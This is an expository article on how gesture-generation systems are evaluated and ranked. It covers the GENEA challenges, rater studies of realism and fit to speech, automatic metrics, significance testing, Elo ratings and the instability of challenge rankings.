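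Two systems can get the same mean score from different patterns of answers. SF and that baseline had the same score, but raters had much stronger opinions about SF. Counting both directions, they answered "clearly better" 646 times when judging SF and 408 times when judging the baseline. SF may produce more distinctive gestures that are sometimes very apt and sometimes badly wrong. The scale also counts one clear preference as exactly two slight ones, which is convenient but arbitrary.

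Another weakness remained from 2020. The question covered both rhythm and meaning, so a low score could mean that the gestures were badly timed or that they were unrelated to the content. Kucherenko and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the two.

### Fit to the conversation partner

Systems in the 2023 challenge also received the conversation partner's speech and motion, which they could use to react as a listener might, for example by nodding at the end of a question or leaning back at a surprising remark. To test whether the systems used this input, the organisers had to change the partner's behaviour and keep everything else the same.

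They picked 29 passages in which the partner was talking and the recorded listener visibly reacted. Each system generated the listener's motion twice, first from the real conversation and then with the partner's speech and motion replaced by those of a partner from another conversation. Raters watched both versions next to the real partner, in videos that differed only in the listener's motion, and chose the one in which that motion was "better suited for the interaction".

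The organisers could not create this comparison for human motion because nobody had recorded the same person saying the same words to two different partners. They instead used motion from a different conversation, which matched neither the partner nor the listener's own speech. The two human videos therefore differed in more ways than a system's two videos did, and the human score of 0.63 is probably higher than any system could reach.

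The best entry scored only 0.09. One of the two baselines ignored the partner and scored −0.01, as expected. The other adapted the same system to use information about the partner and scored 0.07, just above chance.

Two entries scored below chance, SH with −0.21 and SG with −0.09, even though SG was the best entry for fit to its own speech. A system that ignored the partner would score about 0, so these two must have responded to the partner, but raters preferred the motion made for the wrong partner. Kucherenko and colleagues don't know why. The systems may have handled listening badly, or the artificial combination of two conversations may have confused them.

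### Same motion, different speech

The 2022 and 2023 tests still showed raters two different movements, one of which might look better. Nagy and colleagues removed this difference in their benchmark by changing the sound between videos. Both videos show the same motion, but one has the speech the system generated it for, and the other has a different passage by the same speaker. Raters answer the question "In which video do the character's movements fit the speech better?"

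Raters might also prefer one passage of speech to another, perhaps because it is more interesting. Nagy and colleagues therefore used each passage as the matched sound and as the mismatched sound equally often. Their score is a percentage in which clear preferences count double, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2022 figures.

Nagy and colleagues used this test to check six published models whose developers had measured fit by asking raters about it directly or by having them compare different systems' videos. By their count, the developers had reported a fit close to or better than that of human motion for every model except AMUSE.

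| | Fit reported by the developers | Fit in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuseStyleGesture | About 4.1 out of 5 (human motion 4.2) | About 60% |
| HoloGest | 4.47 out of 5 (human motion 4.61) | About 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | Semantic accuracy of 0.41 (human motion 0.37) | About 57% |
| ConvoFusion | 2.97 out of 5 for meaning (human motion 3.53) | Near 50% |
| RAG-Gesture | Preferred to human motion 44.6% of the time | Near 50% |
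| AMUSE | Beat human motion 35% of the time, lost 52% | Near 50% |
| Human motion | | About 74% |

Three of the models produced gestures that suited the speech no better than they suited a randomly chosen passage. ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture had been the two best models for realism, as we would expect if attractive motion had raised their earlier ratings for fit.

The results for the top two models are further evidence. In the HoloGest paper, raters scored HoloGest much higher than DiffuseStyleGesture for fit to the speech, by 4.47 to 3.91. In the new tests, HoloGest's motion looked far more realistic, but the two models fitted the speech about equally well. The earlier raters may have reported a difference in realism as a difference in fit.

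The new results don't refute every earlier claim. Semantic Gesticulator normally looks up gestures that suit the meaning of the words, but its developers removed this look-up for the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about the full system. Other models had to be retrained on a dataset that was new to them. The result for RAG-Gesture is stronger evidence, because its developers had originally trained it on this dataset and submitted it with its gesture look-up working. It was supposed to produce meaningful gestures, and the recorded speaker had made at least one in about 59% of the test passages.

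By April 2026, Nagy and colleagues had added a seventh model, from the creators of a large conversation dataset called Seamless Interaction. It matched human motion for realism and came very close for fit, although it had not been trained on the benchmark's own dataset. So near-human fit is possible, at least on this material. Because the model learned from different data, the comparison can't show whether its success came from its design or its training recordings.

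Raters in this study also ticked reasons for their choices. They ticked rhythm and timing far more often than meaning, emphasis or emotion, for every model and for human motion. A high score therefore probably means that the gestures came at the right moments, and a model can get one even if its gestures convey little meaning.

### Specific is not the same as suitable

Mismatching measures specificity, which is whether gestures suit their own speech better than they suit other speech. This can differ from how well the gestures fit their own speech. Nagy and colleagues describe a hypothetical system whose gestures match any sentence well. It would score about 50%, the same as a system whose gestures match nothing.

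An invented example shows how far apart the two qualities can be. Suppose we could measure true fit from 0 to 10:

| | Fit to its own speech | Fit to other speech | Result of mismatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| System B | 5 | 2 | Well above 50% |

System B wins the test, but anyone who watched the two characters talk would prefer System A.

The problem arises in practice because many ordinary gestures are unspecific. People often move their hands up and down to the rhythm of their speech, and the same movement can suit many sentences, whereas holding up three fingers suits very few. Nagy and colleagues expect their test to be more sensitive to specific gestures, but rhythmic gestures are so much more common that they probably still influence the results more.

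The human score partly answers this objection. Human speakers also make many rhythmic gestures, and their motion still scored about 74%, so systems near 50% lack something that human gesturing has. But a score of 60% instead of 57% doesn't show that one system's gestures suit the speech better, and training a system to maximise this score might make its gestures more distinctive without making them more suitable.

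Asking raters directly how well the gestures fit would in principle measure suitability, but motion quality then influences their scores again. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (Milkin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used direct questions to compare four models trained on the same data. One group of raters watched silent clips and scored how human the motion looked. Another group heard the speech and gave separate scores for timing and for how well the gestures matched the content.

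Human-likeness correlated with timing at 0.65 and with content at 0.62, even though different people gave the ratings. Timing and content correlated with each other at 0.97. The models with the best timing may also have produced the most meaningful gestures, but it is at least as likely that raters formed one impression and used it for both ratings. Splitting the question into rhythm and meaning, as the GENEA organisers recommended in 2020, may therefore not be enough to separate them.

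Researchers still ask raters direct questions. *Vision-Language System using Open-Source LLMs for Gestures in Medical Interpreter Robots* (2026) states that its study followed the 2023 GENEA Challenge, but its 26 raters scored each robot video from 0 to 10 for how well the movements reflected the speech, a method the GENEA organisers no longer recommend. The new system led its rival by 0.54 points for human-likeness and 0.44 for fit with the speech, and its lead in fit may partly reflect its lead in human-likeness.

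*SiGnature* (2026) and *RoboGesture* (2026) had raters compare videos from different systems and judge rhythm and meaning alongside how natural or physically plausible the motion looked. Such a comparison is useful for finding out which character people prefer overall, but it is weak evidence that a system has learned to follow speech.

### Automatic metrics

Raters are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test a new version every day, so researchers have proposed many formulas that score motion automatically. The GENEA organisers discourage people from using these formulas in place of raters, but the challenges are a good way to test the formulas, because many systems have both human ratings and automatic scores.

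In 2022 Kucherenko and colleagues tested five metrics. Two compared a system's average acceleration and jerk with those of the human recordings. Another compared how often joints moved at different speeds. A fourth, canonical correlation analysis, compared a system's poses with those the recorded person had made.

The fifth, the Fréchet gesture distance, compares the general character of two collections of motion. A neural network first reduces each piece of motion to a short list of numbers that describe it. The metric then compares these numbers for human and generated motion:

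FGD = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the averages for human and generated motion, *Σ*₁ and *Σ*₂ describe how the numbers vary and how they vary together, and "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. The first part of the formula grows when the typical motion differs, and the second grows when the variety differs, so a system that repeated one lifelike gesture would still get a poor score.

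This was the only metric that tracked human-likeness. Its rank correlation with the raters' medians was −0.49 in the full-body tier and −0.51 in the upper-body tier, negative because a smaller distance should mean better motion. It therefore put roughly three-quarters of the pairs of systems in the same order as the raters did, compared with half for guessing. The results for the other four metrics were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

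The metrics can be misleading about individual systems. One of the least human-like full-body entries, with a median of 30, was among the best for jerk, acceleration and speed. Forgerons, the second most human-like entry in that tier, wasn't in the top three on any metric. Even the Fréchet distance had large errors. One mid-ranked upper-body entry had a distance of 194, while no other system in that tier exceeded 29.

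The Fréchet distance also can't measure fit to speech. If someone shuffled all of a system's motion so that every sentence had the wrong gestures, the distance would stay the same. Of the five metrics, only canonical correlation analysis would change, because it compares each clip with its own recording. Its rank correlation with appropriateness was −0.49 in the upper-body tier, but weaker and not statistically significant in the full-body tier.

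Other researchers have designed metrics specifically for fit, with little success so far. One popular type measures how close each sharp change in a character's movement is to a beat in the speech. In the benchmark by Nagy and colleagues, RAG-Gesture came closest to the human value on such a metric (0.648 against 0.645), but raters' judgments put its fit near chance. Milkin and colleagues found that a similar metric correlated negatively with all five qualities their raters scored, including timing. In the version they used, a character that moved once, exactly on a beat, and then froze would get a perfect score.

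They tested 13 metrics, and none predicted all five qualities well. A metric that compares the meaning of the transcript with the motion did not correlate significantly with any of them. Coverage, the share of human motion samples that have a generated sample close by, was one of the best predictors of the ratings for timing and content, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.70. Coverage does not use the speech, which is further reason to suspect that the ratings for fit partly reflected the general quality of the motion.

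Milkin and colleagues also combined the 13 metrics into a formula for each quality, which raised the correlation with the content ratings to 0.78. They predicted each clip's rating using a formula fitted to the other clips. But the 60 clips came from only four models, so each fit included 14 clips from the same model as the clip being predicted. The formula might do worse on a system it had not been fitted to.

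Developers still present automatic scores as evidence of quality. *GestureFAR* (2026) describes its system's low Fréchet distance as "indicating the highest overall realism". In the benchmark by Nagy and colleagues, Fréchet distance separated the two least realistic models from the other four, but the model with the lowest distance, Semantic Gesticulator, ranked fourth of the six when raters judged realism.

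## From scores to a ranking

Sorting the conditions by average score doesn't yet give a ranking, because some adjacent conditions would swap places if the organisers repeated the study. In the 2023 test of fit to the speech, entry SF scored 0.20, SK 0.18, SE and SI 0.16, and SD 0.14. Those scores came from 600 raters, and another 600 might have put the five entries in a different order.

### Margins of error

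A confidence interval shows how much a score could vary by chance. If the organisers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of raters would give.

The width depends on how much the answers vary and how many there are. Entry SG received 1,807 answers on the scale from −2 to 2, with a standard deviation of 1.43:

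1.96 × 1.43 / √1,807 ≈ 0.07

SG's score was therefore 0.39 ± 0.07. To halve the margin, the organisers would have needed four times as many answers.

This formula assumes that the answers are independent. They were not fully independent, because each rater gave dozens of answers and all of them concerned the same 41 clips. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, especially about how the systems would do on other speech.

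### 105 comparisons

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, so organisers usually test each pair of conditions directly. To compare human-likeness in 2023, Kucherenko and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the ratings of one condition tend to be higher than those of another. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equal. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is at most 0.05.

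In earlier years the organisers compared only scores that the same rater gave on the same page, which cancels out the effect of strict and lenient raters. In 2023 there were 15 conditions but only eight videos per page, so any two conditions appeared together on only about a quarter of the pages. The new test could use all the ratings.

Fifteen conditions make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good and the organisers accepted every p-value up to 0.05, they could expect about five false differences. To prevent this, the organisers use the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be at or below 0.05/105, or about 0.0005. The next must be at or below 0.05/104, the one after that 0.05/103, and so on. At the first failure they stop and treat all the remaining pairs as undecided. This keeps the chance of even one false difference at 5% or less.

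For the two tests of appropriateness, Kucherenko and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares averages, with the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It allows some false differences but keeps their expected share of all the reported differences at 5% or less. These are the results:

| What raters judged | Pairs that differed | Undecided pairs | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 93 | 12 | Holm-Bonferroni |
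| Fit to the speech | 56 | 49 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Fit to the partner | 45 | 60 | Benjamini-Hochberg |

The gap between the first row and the other two would probably be wider if the organisers had used the same correction throughout. The 56th-smallest p-value for fit to the speech had to be below about 0.027, whereas Holm-Bonferroni would have required it to be below 0.001.

The counts also make the entries look easier to tell apart than they were. In both tests of appropriateness, 14 of the significant pairs come from the human reference, which was far ahead of all 14 artificial systems. Among the artificial systems alone, 42 of 91 pairs differed significantly in fit to the speech and 31 of 91 in fit to the partner. About a dozen of those 31 involve SH, the entry that did clearly worse than chance.

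### Why the result is a partial order

With so many undecided pairs, the result is a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite order and others do not. Three of the 2023 entries show why the organisers can't simply turn this into a list with shared places:

| Pair | Scores for fit to the speech | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| SJ and SF | 0.27 and 0.20 | No |
| SF and SD | 0.20 and 0.14 | No |
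| SJ and SD | 0.27 and 0.14 | Yes |

SJ's gestures suited their speech better than SD's, but a reader can't say where SF belongs. SF was not significantly different from either system, but it can't be equal to both, because SJ and SD differ. It must differ from at least one of them, and the study was too small to show which.

Some organisers group entries into tiers instead. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes how the organisers of FOMO25, a brain-scan challenge, did this. For each pair of entries, they swapped the two entries' predictions for randomly chosen patients and recalculated the ranks, 100,000 times. If the swaps often produced a gap as large as the real one, the difference could easily be due to chance. One entry counted as better than another only if it was significantly better on every task. The organisers then went down the list and put neighbours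 without a significant difference in the same tier. Most of the clear differences were between entries near the top and entries near the bottom.

Tiers are easier to read than a grid of 105 comparisons, but their boundaries can be arbitrary. If the organisers put SJ and SF together because they don't differ significantly, SD has to go into a lower tier, although it doesn't differ significantly from SF either.

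### Elo ratings

A living leaderboard must also rank new systems that arrive after others have collected their votes. Testing every newcomer against every older system would soon become expensive. GENEA Workshop's *About the Leaderboard* explains that the organisers chose an Elo-style system because it works when scores change continuously and some pairs of systems have never been compared.

Elo ratings come from chess. Nagy and colleagues calculate them with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system one number, *R*, and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between two numbers:

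P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A and B have the same rating, the exponent is 0 and A wins half the time. If A is 200 points ahead, its probability of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316, or 76%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every system's rating would not change any of the probabilities.

A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Nagy and colleagues count a clear preference as two wins and a slight preference as one, and they split ties equally. The benchmark fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings, whereas chess ratings change after every game and depend on the order of play. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers use a bootstrap. They draw a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with some votes repeated and others left out, and fit the ratings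 again. After many repetitions, the spread of each system's ratings gives its confidence interval.

The model can also predict the results of pairings that never took place. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 60%. In each case the odds are 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies them to get 2.25 to 1, so it predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time.

This prediction depends on transitivity, the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must also be better than C, by at least as much. Human preferences don't always behave this way. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on language models that judge other models' answers, gives two reasons that also apply to people. When answers are almost equally good, a judge may be unable to see the small differences and may choose inconsistently. Judges may also weigh up several qualities at once. Here is how that could happen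 with three invented gesture systems, ranked on each quality:

| | Smoothness | Amount of movement | Recognisable gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| System B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| System C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If raters choose the system that is better on two of the three qualities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same rating and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, even though one system in each pair always wins.

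Organisers can reduce the harm by having each system meet many others. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tried this with 20 language models, using another language model as the judge. When every model met every other, the ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.81 for AlpacaEval, which measures each model against a single reference model. After a correction for judges' preference for long answers, the figures were 0.96 and 0.95, so the choice of opponents mattered much less than answer length. Statisticians have also developed models that drop the assumption, such as the one in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), but these don't give each system the single number that makes Elo ratings easy to read.

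### Motion realism near the human reference

Nagy and colleagues report these ratings in the April 2026 version of their paper. Raters watched the benchmark's silent videos and chose the character that gestured "more like a real person". The last column applies the formula to the difference between each model's rating and that of the human recordings.

| | Elo rating | Projected win rate against human motion |
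|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 1133 | |
| ConvoFusion | 1102 | 46% |
| RAG-Gesture | 1088 | 44% |
| HoloGest | 1084 | 43% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1070 | 41% |
| AMUSE | 824 | 14% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 8% |

The two weakest models have the widest confidence intervals only because the researchers stopped collecting votes on them once their place at the bottom was clear. When raters gave reasons for their choices, they mentioned glitches and impossible movements much more often for these two than for the others.

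Nagy and colleagues conclude that motion realism has become saturated on this dataset, meaning the test no longer separates the leading models well. By the formula, ConvoFusion should beat Semantic Gesticulator in about 55% of comparisons, and detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 900 votes on that pair alone. RAG-Gesture is 4 points ahead of HoloGest, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%. Detecting that difference would take nearly 60,000 votes, about three times the number the whole benchmark has collected.

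The seventh model matched the human recordings, so new models have even less room to score higher. A new model could still improve on the others in ways that matter to users, but the improvement may not be visible in silent ten-second clips of a masked character without feet.

Motion can still be imperfect when scores saturate, because the human recordings contain capture errors and the people in them vary in how expressively they gesture. Raters ticked "recognisable gestures" about as often in favour of the leading models as in favour of the human recordings. This surprised Nagy and colleagues, because critics have often described artificial gestures as well-timed hand waving. They suspect that some raters may not have understood the option.

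### The entry that beat the human reference

In 2022, GestureMaster's median human-likeness score was higher than that of the human motion-capture reference, by one point in the full-body tier and six points in the upper-body tier. The organisers found the differences statistically significant and knew of no earlier case in which artificial gestures had scored higher than motion capture.

A one-point gap can be significant because the 2022 test compared scores from the same page. If many raters rated GestureMaster slightly higher than the recording beside it, the test can detect this pattern even when the two medians are almost the same.

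Raters saw an avatar driven by motion capture, not an actual person. Errors in motion capture mean that it does not always look completely human, according to the 2023 report by Kucherenko and colleagues. The result therefore does not show that GestureMaster gestured better than a person.

A few faults can reverse a result. Suppose recorded motion scores 75 on nine clips out of ten, and 30 on the tenth, where the fingers twitch. Its average is 70.5, so a system that scores 72 on every clip has a higher average, even though the recorded motion scored higher on nine clips out of ten. Medians are less sensitive to rare faults than averages, but they also fall when faults are common.

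GestureMaster was likely to benefit from this because it replayed recordings that its team had picked by hand. In effect, raters were comparing selected human motion with unselected human motion. Its lead was larger in the upper-body tier, probably because the frozen legs made the human reference look odd.

The silent clips also left out the hardest part of gesturing, which is matching the speech. GestureMaster was far behind the human reference on this, so its gestures would not seem superhuman overall, even if they were graceful.

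The human reference is a poor ceiling for the scores. Its median in 2023 was 71 out of 100, even after the organisers had excluded clips with obvious capture errors. Kucherenko and colleagues attribute the missing 29 points to remaining faults in the recordings, an avatar without a mouth or moving eyes, and people's reluctance to give very high marks. For their own benchmark, Nagy and colleagues checked 108 clips by hand for flickering and for body parts passing through each other. They warn that most studies in their survey skipped this check, and that skipping it can lower the score of the human recordings and make a system seem closer to human motion than it is.

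### Same entries, different winner

The methods described so far deal mostly with chance variation between raters. A ranking can also change if the organisers choose a different measure, combine the results differently or test on other cases. The best-known evidence comes from medical imaging. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) examined 150 challenges held up to 2016, comprising 549 tasks. Where the number of test cases was reported, half the tasks had 20 or fewer. Only 6% of all tasks came with information about statistical tests.

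Maier-Hein and colleagues then recalculated the rankings for the 2015 challenges in segmentation, in which a program outlines something in a scan, such as a tumour. One common measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between the program's outline and an expert's. A popular variant ignores the most extreme 5% of the gaps. A program that draws an excellent outline but adds one stray dot on the other side of the scan scores very badly on the Hausdorff distance but well on the variant. In one task, the program ranked last of ten moved to first when the researchers switched to the variant.

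Rankings also changed with the way organisers combined results from different scans. This invented example uses the Dice score, which measures how much two outlined areas overlap, from 0 to 1:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Program B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

B wins on the mean and A on the median. A also wins if the organisers rank the programs on each scan and then average the ranks, because it comes first on two scans out of three. A hospital would probably prefer B, which never fails badly. In the real data, rankings were more stable when organisers used the mean and combined the scores before ranking the programs.

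The ranking can also depend on which expert's outlines the systems are scored against. Some tasks had outlines from several people, which allowed 13 comparisons between experts. Changing the expert altered the ranking in 15% of these comparisons with the Dice score and in 46% with the Hausdorff distance.

Finally, Maier-Hein and colleagues used a bootstrap to test how much the rankings depended on the particular scans. The winner's position was stable in only 21% of tasks when teams were ranked by Dice score, and in 11% when they were ranked by Hausdorff distance. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could have reached first place if a single scan had been removed.

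GENEA has thousands of ratings but few test clips, so part of this problem applies to it too. If one of the 41 clips in 2023 happened to suit a particular system, hiring more raters would have made that system's score more precise without removing the advantage.

### Small leads in recent work

Several of the same researchers later asked how often a claimed improvement in medical imaging might be due to chance. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) studied 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on classification and 10% of those on segmentation tested whether the difference was significant.

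In classification, where a program might decide whether a scan shows a disease, the median lead in accuracy was 0.01, or five images on a test set of the median size, 500. How convincing such a lead is depends on how often the two programs disagree. Suppose that exactly one of them is right on 25 of the images, the new program on 15 and the other on 10. A fair coin tossed 25 times would give at least 15 heads about 21% of the time. If the programs disagreed on only five images and the new one was right on all five, the lead would be more convincing, because five tosses would all give heads only about 3% of the time.

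Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's winning method was not really better than the runner-up. It was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% for 58% and 25% respectively. They calculated that researchers would need test sets at least eight times as large in classification and ten times as large in segmentation to support a lead of 0.01.

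The papers rarely reported how often methods agreed, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other datasets. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the conclusion held when they assumed more or less agreement. These were also ordinary papers, whose authors chose their own comparisons. A challenge removes that choice, but results from five images are still weak evidence.

Some recent challenges publish the uncertainty along with the ranking. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provided free software for this. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes RARE25, a challenge on spotting early cancer in images of the gullet. On the main measure, the winning team, ISMY, came first in 60% of bootstrap samples and the team UT in 30%. On another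 measure of how well the systems found the rare cancers, UT came first in 58% of samples and a third team in 40%, so ISMY almost never won. The official ranking alone does not show how much ISMY's victory depended on the choice of measure.

A ranking can also be quite firm near the top. In MARIO, a challenge on eye scans, the confidence intervals of the first two teams did not overlap, while those of the third- to ninth-placed teams overlapped heavily. In a second task, predicting how the disease would develop, no two teams differed significantly. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) attributes the best score there almost entirely to correct predictions that a patient would remain stable, the most common outcome.

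### Rankings on fresh test data

There is a good reply to these worries. If rankings were mostly accidents of the test set, they should fall apart on new data, and in several well-studied cases they haven't. The most famous concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that thousands of papers have used to compare image-recognition models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected new photographs and tested existing models on them. These are the five best models in one version of the test, in which a model gets credit if the right label is among its top five guesses:

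| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pnasnet_large_tf | 96.2 | 95.6 | 1 | 2 |
| nasnet_large_tf | 96.2 | 95.7 | 2 | 1 |
| nasnetalarge | 96.0 | 95.3 | 3 | 4 |
| pnasnet5large | 96.0 | 95.5 | 4 | 3 |
| polynet | 95.6 | 94.9 | 5 | 5 |

Every model did worse on the new photographs, but none of the top eleven moved more than one place. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, concludes from similar work on other image collections that scores fall on new data but the better models remain better. Sculley and colleagues write that they were deeply surprised, because they had expected years of reusing the same test to produce models that were good only at that test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats this as a reason to trust ImageNet for ranking models but not for predicting how many mistakes they will make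 elsewhere.

Rewording test questions seems to have little effect on how language models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded versions of standard questions. Their accuracy mostly fell, but their order stayed largely the same.

These results are more consistent with the worries than they seem. Eight of the top eleven ImageNet models swapped places with a neighbour, usually one within 0.1 points of their own score. A partial order would lead us to expect such swaps between close scores within a stable broad order. ImageNet is also large enough to give margins of about 0.2 points, which a challenge with 20 scans or 41 clips can't match.

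The size of the new test matters as well. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports on a public leaderboard that ranks search engines on 5,793 test queries. On 45 private queries, the leaderboard's top system had an expected rank of third or fourth, depending on the measure, and its possible ranks were much more spread out. Forty-five queries are too few to show whether the system dropped because its developers had tuned it to the public queries.

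Rankings are least likely to hold when the task changes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' ranks on tests of common sense with their ranks on other tasks that should need it. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top three were seldom the same. Differences in how the models were prepared may explain part of this. Wang and Heckel found that models ranked quite differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, until they were trained for each one. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it agreed even before this training.

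Evidence on whether GENEA rankings hold up when systems are tested again is limited but mildly encouraging. Three entries from 2023 with well-separated scores kept their order when Werner and colleagues retested them in virtual reality. The organisers also reused a 2022 entry as a baseline in 2023, with slightly different settings, and it finished near the middle for human-likeness in both years.

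## What a dozen entries can and cannot show

A challenge has two sample sizes, the number of ratings and the number of entries. More ratings make each entry's score more precise, but even a firm ranking doesn't show why the entries finished in that order. The number of entries limits how much anyone can learn about the design choices behind the scores, because each entry is only one example of those choices.

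In the full-body part of GENEA 2022, raters gave 9,196 scores for human-likeness, but those scores covered only eight entries. The entries' medians ranged from 30 to 71, with a standard deviation of about 13.3 points. Imagine ten entries with the same spread, five of which use the transcript and five of which don't. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages would be:

√(13.3²/5 + 13.3²/5) ≈ 8.4

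The groups would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Even an unlimited number of raters would barely lower that threshold, because each median was already accurate to within about two points and nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between the entries.

Kucherenko and colleagues know of no other joint comparison with as many gesture systems, but they say ten teams are too few to draw strong conclusions about which architectures to prefer.

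### What GENEA 2022 left undecided

The organisers published a table of the entries' features, ordered by median human-likeness, and looked for patterns in it. All ten teams used the audio, so their results cannot show whether audio helps. Six also used the transcript. The four that did not came second, fourth, ninth and tenth, which suggests no clear advantage either way.

The result for fingers was even less informative. Five teams animated the fingers and five kept them still. The first group's finishing places add up to 27 and the second group's to 28, the most even split possible.

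A permutation test shows how strong a pattern would have to be. If five of ten entries share a feature, there are 252 ways to choose the five places they occupy. If the feature makes no difference, all 252 are equally likely. In the most extreme result, the five entries take either the top five places or the bottom five, which accounts for two of the 252:

p = 2/252 ≈ 0.008

This p-value is well below the usual limit of 0.05. But the organisers' table lists eleven yes-or-no features, and if a reader tests eight of them, the simplest correction for multiple tests lowers the limit to 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Even a perfect separation does not meet that limit. If the entries in fifth and sixth place swap, the p-value doubles to 0.016.

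The test is weaker still when fewer entries share the feature:

| Entries with the feature, out of ten | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The first row fits GestureMaster, which stitches clips together. Kucherenko and colleagues call its success their main and clear observation, and they advise developers who want human-like motion to consider the same approach. The ratings leave little doubt that this entry looked best, but they provide only one example as evidence about clip stitching in general.

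In 2022, the five neural-network teams that represented joint rotations with rotation matrices, or a shortened form of them, all ranked above the three that used exponential maps or a close relative. There are 56 ways to arrange three entries among eight places, two of which separate the groups perfectly, so the p-value is 2/56, or 0.036. This would not be significant after correcting for eight tests. Kucherenko and colleagues call the finding weak and inconclusive, partly because the teams had put in such unequal effort.

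With twelve entries, six of which share a feature, the smallest possible p-value drops to 0.002, so a perfect separation between the two groups would be statistically significant. Real features rarely separate entries perfectly, however, because the entries differ in so many other ways.

### Features that come in bundles

All four teams that told their systems who was speaking also used the transcript. If those teams had done best, nobody could have told whether the speaker's identity helped on its own.

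Statistical adjustment can't make up for a sample this small. A formula with a separate effect for each of eight features, plus a starting value, has nine unknowns, so it would usually fit ten scores closely even if they were random.

Kucherenko and colleagues also point out that the two most human-like neural-network entries were both stochastic, meaning that they can produce different motion each time they receive the same speech. This could plausibly help, because a system trained to give one best answer tends to average over many possible gestures, which leaves it with small, dull movements. But four of the nine neural-network entries were stochastic, so two of them would take the top two places by chance one time in six (4/9 × 3/8).

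### Testing a metric on ten systems

The same limit applies when researchers use challenge results to check an automatic metric, because each system supplies one pair of numbers, its metric score and its human rating. In 2022 the full-body tier had ten conditions and the upper-body tier had eleven. With ten conditions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.49, positive or negative, to be significant. The correlation for the Fréchet gesture distance was only just significant, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.029 in the two tiers.

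Kucherenko and colleagues calculated six correlations per tier and did not correct for the number of tests. Correcting for six tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, and none of the correlations would meet it. The second tier also does not independently confirm the first, because six of the ten teams entered both.

The conditions also include the human recordings. Their distance from themselves is zero by definition, and raters put them near the top, so including them automatically strengthens the correlations. Without them, the correlations weaken from −0.49 to −0.42 and from −0.51 to −0.45, with p-values of about 0.12 and 0.07.

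A small sample can also make a useful metric look worthless. Three other metrics had correlations of −0.36 with human-likeness in the full-body tier, which was not significant with ten conditions but would have been with 17. The 2022 results are therefore a good reason not to rely on these metrics, but they don't prove that the metrics measure nothing.

### Who enters

Ten entries are a small sample of all gesture systems, and not a random one, because teams decide for themselves whether to enter and whether to finish. Of the sixteen teams that signed up in 2020, eleven dropped out. Kucherenko and colleagues report the reasons two of them gave. One no longer had enough people, and the other was dissatisfied with its results. Participation then grew to ten teams in 2022 and twelve in 2023.

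When teams with poor results leave a challenge, a difficult method looks safer than it is. Suppose eight teams try method A, six give up, and the other two score 60. Three teams try method B, and all score 55. Method A wins, but a newcomer who chooses it has perhaps one chance in four of getting a usable system.

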